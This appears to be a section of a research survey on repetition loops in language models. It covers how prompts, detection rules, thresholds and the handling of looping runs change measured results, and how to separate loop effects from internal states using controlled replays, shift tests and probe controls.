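A companion paper, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), shows how strongly the prompt and the model can interact. It uses the same two-token test as the comparison of 17 models. The test counts how many random starts end with one token repeating forever. A model is classed as a "funnel" if at least 30% of starts end in a repeating token and at least 30% end at the same token, and as "none" if at most 10% end in a repeating token. Vera Zúñiga then put the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents in front of the input.

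| Model | Starts ending in a repeating token | With the nine-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B | 21% | 98% |
| Minerva-3B | 33% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M (deduplicated) | 43% | 2% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 51% | 0% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 56% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 57% | 1% |

When the prompt changed, the two models least prone to repetition became the most prone, and the other four almost stopped repeating. Two studies that each used a different one of these prompts would therefore rank the models in nearly opposite orders, and each could report a difference between models under a fixed procedure. The two-manipulation test needs several models under several procedures, because changing one thing at a time from a single starting point can miss such a reversal.

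Neither the length nor the style of the prompt explained the changes. In one model, the share of starts that ended in a repeating token was 95% without a prompt, 1% after a single start-of-text token, 100% after nine tokens of prose and 0% after nine tokens of chat formatting. The inputs were pairs of random tokens, which real text rarely contains, but the reversal also occurred when Vera Zúñiga used neighboring tokens from real text. But training that raised one model's score on an instruction-following test by 60.5 points did not change its class.

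This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that different models fall into the same paraphrase cycles. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect, and Vera Zúñiga suggests that the shared instruction to paraphrase may produce the shared cycle. Running the paraphrase experiment on models without instruction training would test this.

A model's prediction can also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), each model read a token twice and predicted the next one. Among the tokens that the model didn't predict again, switching from 32-bit numbers to the less precise bfloat16 format changed the prediction for 2% of tokens in one model and 80% in another.

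All the work on rings and two-token inputs comes from one independent researcher, and mostly from small models. Only Pythia has public checkpoints from the stage of training when the growth rate changed sign, so nobody can check the shape of that change in another family. The procedures are also very unlike normal use, where a model reads far more than two tokens and never rewrites what it has written. The numbers shouldn't be applied to chatbots or agents, but the logic of the two-manipulation test doesn't depend on them.

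Vera Zúñiga also reports four retracted conclusions, along with smaller errors. In one, a quantity that was exactly zero in all 24 measurements appeared to correlate with the growth rate at 0.83. The ranking function broke ties by position in the list, so the correlation reflected the order in which the measurements were stored.

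## How can a study separate the effect of a loop from the state it wants to measure?

A study can vary the loop and the suspected state separately, much as the two-manipulation test varies the procedure and the model. But researchers first have to choose how to find the loops and what to do with the runs that contain them, and both choices can change the result.

### What each detection rule misses

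Suppose a response repeats "I am a disgrace." 86 times, with only a space between copies. The consecutive-word detector that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found inadequate would miss this loop because no word appears twice in a row. The rule that Pipis and colleagues used would catch it. If each copy is five tokens long, the same 30-token sequence occurs about 80 times, and their rule requires only 20 occurrences.

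In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) look for a phrase of at least 10 characters that repeats at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output. The 86 copies fill about 1,460 characters, so this rule would catch them in a response of up to about 29,000 characters but miss them in a longer one.

Rules that count exact repeats of a sequence miss a loop of short lines if the model numbers each line. They can also flag a program that contains the same block of code in 20 places, unless they require the copies to be adjacent.

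A compression ratio does not require choosing a sequence length. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short reference to an earlier copy, so the 86 copies shrink to a few dozen bytes. But a short loop hardly affects the ratio of a long response. If 20,000 characters of prose compress to 40% of their size and a 2,000-character loop compresses to almost nothing, the ratio for the whole response is still 36%. Computing the ratio in a sliding window makes short loops easier to detect, but tables and code also compress well and can be mistaken for loops.

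All these rules can miss a semantic loop. Comparing sentence meanings, as Duan and colleagues did with clusters of hidden states, can find one, but it also flags runs in which the model is usefully rechecking its work. This method is therefore better for choosing which runs to read than for discarding runs automatically.

For agents, the rules differ mainly in what has to repeat:

- Chen and colleagues require the same call and the same observation, at any distance. They note that OpenHands, an agent platform, waits until both have occurred four times in a row. Their server-counting agent made its call three times, so it looped by their rule but not by OpenHands'. An agent that alternates between two calls never triggers the OpenHands rule.
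- *CANDID* (2026) checks whether the latest actions repeat a pattern of two to four steps, then asks the same model to confirm the loop from a screenshot and its recent history. A five-step cycle can escape the check, and a stuck model may be a poor judge of whether it is stuck.
- *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts pairs of states and actions, since a repeated action can be useful once the state has changed. It leaves the step number out of the state, because otherwise every state would look new.
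- *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) also looks for stretches of approximately similar behavior, and warns the agent only that they may indicate a lack of progress.

A timestamp in the tool's output is enough to defeat a rule that requires identical observations, so researchers should remove such details before comparing.

### How the threshold changes the result

Pipis and colleagues recalculated their loop rates at temperature 0 with different thresholds. Each column heading gives the length of the sequence in tokens and the number of times it must appear.

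| Model | 10 × 10 | 10 × 20 | 10 × 40 | 30 × 20 | 30 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 58% | 52% | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 47% | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 59% | 38% | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72% | 37% | 16% | 10% | 9% |

The threshold affects the models' ranking as well as their loop rates. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops more than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under the loosest rule, about as often when a 10-token sequence must appear 20 times, and much less under the other three rules. The loosest rule mostly adds false positives, but the ranking changes even among the strict rules. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops less than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B when the required count is 20 and more when it is 60.

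A high threshold can also exclude long loops. Responses could be at most 30,000 tokens long, so a 400-token loop that started halfway through had room for only 37 passes. It would count as a loop at a threshold of 20 but not at 60.

A researcher who tries several thresholds for flagging loops and keeps the one with the clearest result is selecting and testing on the same data, which *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) calls "double dipping". A safer approach is to set the threshold on pilot runs, check by hand some of the responses it flags and some it doesn't, and report how the main result changes under a stricter and a looser threshold.

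### Exclude, cut, keep one pass or adjust?

Excluding looping runs can create a difference between two models that behave identically. Suppose that both models have an uncertainty score of 3 on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and that each model gets equal numbers of both. The true average is 5 for each. One model never loops, while the other loops at the rates of OpenThinker3-1.5B, 51% on hard problems and 13% on easy ones. After exclusion, the second model's average is

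$$\frac{0.87 \times 3 + 0.49 \times 7}{0.87 + 0.49} \approx 4.4.$$

The looping model now appears less uncertain only because more of its hard problems are missing. Averaging hard and easy problems separately and weighting them equally brings its average back to 5. This works only if the excluded runs resemble the remaining ones on problems of the same difficulty. If the most uncertain runs within a difficulty level are also the most likely to loop, the bias remains.

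A researcher can cut each run where the loop begins, which keeps every run in the sample. Kwon and Zou did this before they classified their texts by topic. They lost little text besides the loops, because over 96% of the loops continued to the token limit. But cutting makes looping runs shorter, and many measurements change with position in the text. The researcher can cut the comparison run at the same token to avoid comparing early text with late text. A rule that detects only exact repetition will also place the start of the loop too late if the model was already repeating the same ideas in different words.

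Keeping only one pass through a loop is useful when the repeated statement matters but the number of repetitions doesn't, such as when counting which topics a model mentions. The first pass is best to keep because later passes are increasingly predictable from earlier ones. The researcher should delete the extra passes from the dataset but leave them in the model's input, because running the model again on shorter text would produce different hidden states.

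Adjustment keeps all the text and estimates the effect at a fixed level of repetition. It can remove a real effect if the state causes the loop. Suppose that 40% of runs on impossible puzzles loop, compared with 10% on solvable ones, and that the distress score is 8 in every looping run and 2 in every other run. The average score is 4.4 for impossible puzzles and 2.6 for solvable ones, a difference of 1.8. After adjustment the difference is zero, because impossible and solvable puzzles have the same score among looping runs and the same score among the rest.

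The adjusted result is correct if repeated words raised the score, but wrong if impossible puzzles caused distress and distress caused the loops, because the adjustment then removes the effect under study. Both explanations predict the same numbers, so no statistical method can distinguish them without further information.

### Changing the loop or its context

An experiment can provide that information. Mahaut and Franzon's matched-output design shows that different prompts can lead to the same loop, and a researcher can go further by supplying the loop directly:

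1. Record the measurement during the original loop.
2. Put the same text, with the same number of copies, after an unrelated prompt, such as a request to copy a passage. Add neutral text so that the loop begins at the same position.
3. Run the model over this text without letting it write anything new, and measure the same tokens.
4. Return to the original prompt and replace the loop with a neutral one that has the same period and number of copies.

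If the second measurement matches the first, the words alone are enough to produce that result, so it isn't evidence of a state that existed before the loop and caused it. A state could still be present, since reading despairing text might put a model into the same state as writing it. The neutral loop shows how much repetition contributes regardless of the words.

Steering studies need a comparison that damages the text in a similar way to the steering being tested. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together in Qwen, some of its recipes filled with meaningless codes. They then steered the model in 50 random directions, scaled to disturb the hidden states by about the same amount. Lexical diversity fell to 65% of normal with the random directions and 56% with the three features suppressed. The codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 responses with the random directions, compared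 with 7 of 72 with the features suppressed, so general damage is a poor explanation for them. The match in diversity wasn't exact, but suppressing another set of three features lowered diversity to 30% without producing any codes.

A researcher can also break the loop and measure again. After a fixed number of repetitions, the software adds a neutral sentence, the same one in every run, and takes the measurement there. It then repeats the test with all but one copy of the repeated text deleted. If the reading returns to normal as soon as the loop ends, it probably came from the repeated words. If it stays high until the copies are deleted, the copies were sustaining it. If it stays high even after that, the cause must be in the remaining context.

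### Spurious correlations between series

Neuroscientists have a similar statistical problem because brain activity and behavior both change slowly over a recording. Two series that drift often appear related, and a standard test treats every time point as independent evidence. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

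In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated 10 drifting neurons and an unrelated behavior over 200 trials. The standard test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Testing predictions on held-out data didn't solve the problem. When time points were randomly assigned to training and test sets, the neurons improved the predictions in every simulation. When the sets were continuous blocks of trials, the neurons still improved the predictions in 54% of simulations if the behavior switched between two values, and in 92% if it drifted.

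Keeping each run entirely on one side of the train/test split is safer, because any relationship the probe learns must then hold in runs it wasn't trained on. Runs that share a prompt should all go on the same side.

Error margins should follow the same grouping. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen estimated one rate at 8.3% from 96 responses to eight prompts. Treating the responses as independent gave a 95% interval of 4.3% to 15.6%, while resampling whole prompts gave 0% to 20.8%. If a study has only one run, resampling blocks of text can help, but each block must be much longer than the loop's period. Even then, a run that consists mostly of one loop contains very little information.

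Many studies test a correlation between two series by shifting one of them circularly, so that values pushed off the end return at the beginning. Harris found that this produces too many false positives, because the shift joins the end of the series to its start, and the resulting jump makes the shifted data worse at predicting the other series. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* uses circular shifts but calls the comparison approximate for this reason. The jump would be especially abrupt in a run that begins in prose and ends in a loop.

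Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proposes a linear shift that avoids the join. The researcher takes the middle section of one series and compares it with sections of the other at every shift from $-N$ to $N$. Let $V_s$ be the strength of the association at shift $s$, and let $m$ be the number of shifts, including zero, for which $V_s \geq V_0$. The association is significant at level $\alpha$ if

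$$m \leq \alpha(N+1).$$

With $N = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the test rejects independence only if the unshifted association is higher than all 38 shifted ones. Among any 20 consecutive positions, at most one can have a higher association than every other position within 19 steps of it. If every position is equally likely to be that one, the chance of a false positive is at most 1 in 20. In Harris's example, the test rejected independence in 10 of 1,000 simulations of unrelated series and 869 of 1,000 simulations of related ones.

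The proof requires one series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior doesn't depend on how far the run has gone. Runs that tend to end in loops violate this, so the test is best restricted to text before the loop starts. Inside an exact loop, the test has almost no power. If both series repeat every five tokens, shifts of 5, 10 and 15 in either direction match the unshifted value, so $m$ is at least 7. The low power is reasonable because further passes through the loop add no information.

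A researcher with several runs can pair the words from each run with the activations from another, and check whether words and activations from the same run are more strongly associated than these mismatched pairs. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) used this kind of comparison for neurons. In their examples, a t-value had to be well above the usual cutoff of 2 to be significant. The runs must have equal lengths, so *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* cuts every session to match the shortest one.

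However, this test can't remove a confound. If loops raise both the word count and the activation measure in the same runs, the real pairs will be more strongly associated than the shuffled ones. The test will then correctly detect a relationship that the loops caused.

Randomization protects better. A researcher could switch steering on and off according to a random schedule drawn before the run, then compare the result with those calculated from thousands of unused schedules drawn by the same rule. Harris calls these alternatives pseudosessions. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses them to analyze the side on which a stimulus appeared, but the animals' own choices require other comparisons. Agents pose the same difficulty because what an agent sees depends on what it did earlier. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris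 and Miller, 2023) describes tests for that situation.

### Control tasks for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) check whether a probe is merely memorizing. They give each distinct word a random label, train a probe to predict these labels, and subtract the accuracy on this task from the accuracy on the real one. They call the difference selectivity.

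A useful control for loops is to assign each run a random label and train a probe to predict it. If the probe predicts these labels almost as well as the real ones, it is recognizing individual runs.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table of each word's label can solve the original control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. High accuracy on random run labels is still a clear warning of leakage, but subtracting it doesn't give the accuracy the probe would have had without leakage.

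### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to know whether impossible puzzles put a model into a state of frustration. (The numbers in this example are invented.) They write 100 puzzles, each in a solvable and an impossible version of similar length, and run the model once on each version. They score frustration by how strongly the model's hidden states point in a direction associated with frustrated text, averaged over the run. The average score across puzzles is 1.74 for the impossible versions and 0.75 for the solvable ones.

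A loop-detection rule that was set using other puzzles flags 40 runs on impossible puzzles and 10 on solvable ones. Looping runs average 3.0 in both groups. The other runs average 0.9 on impossible puzzles and 0.5 on solvable ones.

| Analysis | Impossible | Solvable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, whole text | 1.74 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Looping runs excluded | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Adjusted for looping | – | – | 0.30 |
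| Looping runs cut at the onset | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Both versions cut at the same token | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Excluding runs that looped gives a smaller difference than cutting them off before the loop because those runs had higher scores before the loop, 1.4 on impossible puzzles and 1.0 on solvable ones. Adjusting for looping gives the smallest difference because it averages the 0.4 difference among ordinary runs with the zero difference among looping runs. The researchers choose the last analysis because it keeps all the puzzles, leaves out the loops and compares equal lengths. Resampling whole puzzles gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.8.

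The researchers then replay the loops and compare the average score within the original despairing loops (4.0) with the scores for three other combinations of text and context.

| Loop | After an impossible puzzle | After a request to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Despairing | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Changing the words shifts the score by 3.0, compared with only 0.4 for changing the context. Most of the high score inside the loops therefore comes from their wording. Repetition alone seems to add little, because the neutral loop after a request to copy scores about the same as ordinary text on a solvable puzzle.

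Next they break the despairing loops after 20 passes and measure the score on a fixed neutral sentence. The score is 1.3 with all 20 copies in the context and 1.2 with only one, compared with 0.7 for the same sentence after a solvable puzzle. The large rise disappears once the loop is broken, but a smaller difference remains. That difference might be larger than in a typical run, since it comes only from runs that looped.

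The researchers also train a probe to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. When they split tokens at random between training and test sets, the probe is 97% accurate, but it also reaches 95% on labels assigned to runs at random. When they keep both versions of each puzzle on the same side of the split and use only text from before the cut, accuracy falls to 62% on the real labels and 50% on the random ones. Resampling puzzles gives an interval of 55% to 69% for the real labels, so the probe still detects a difference between the two kinds of puzzle, but a much weaker one than the first result suggested.

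Finally, they test whether the score rises and falls with the model's frustrated words. Before the cut, the average correlation within a run is 0.20. When they instead pair each run's words with another run's scores, trimmed to equal length, 180 of 999 random pairings give an average correlation at least as high ($p = 0.18$). Frustrated words and scores both tend to increase as a run goes on, so the correlation is weak evidence that the words track the state from moment to moment.

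The study supports an effect of about 0.5, half of the original estimate, but doesn't establish that the effect is frustration. The model might only represent that a puzzle is difficult, and testing that would require solvable puzzles that are just as hard.

### Should researchers keep the loops as data?

One reasonable objection to removing loops is that it discards useful behavior, and Kwon and Zou make a good case for studying them. They gave 16 open models vague opening phrases such as "Actually," with no chat formatting, and collected 256,000 outputs of up to 4,096 tokens. Repetitive text appeared in 6.8% of all outputs, from 1.9% for the DeepSeek family to 10.3% for Qwen.

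The model families also repeated different text. Phrases such as "let me know" and "thank" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's loops and 0.6% of DeepSeek's, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models often repeated the marks that open and close a block of code. One loop from a Llama model contained working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts, a privacy problem that researchers would have missed if they had filtered out every loop.

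These results are about what models repeat and how often, so repetition doesn't confound them, but they are much weaker evidence about internal states. A model that repeats "let me know" has probably learned a common closing phrase and then copied it. The rates also depend on the procedure. Loops began after an average of about 3,000 characters in DeepSeek and 6,300 in Qwen, so a different token limit could change the gap between the two models' rates.

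Kwon and Zou cut the loops out before analyzing the topics of the remaining text, then studied the loops separately. The invented study could also analyze loops separately, by treating looping as an outcome counted once per run. Loops occurred in 40% of runs with impossible puzzles and 10% of runs with solvable ones, a difference of 30 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 41. Since the researchers chose which version the model received, this is good evidence that impossible puzzles make loops more likely, whether or not the model is frustrated.
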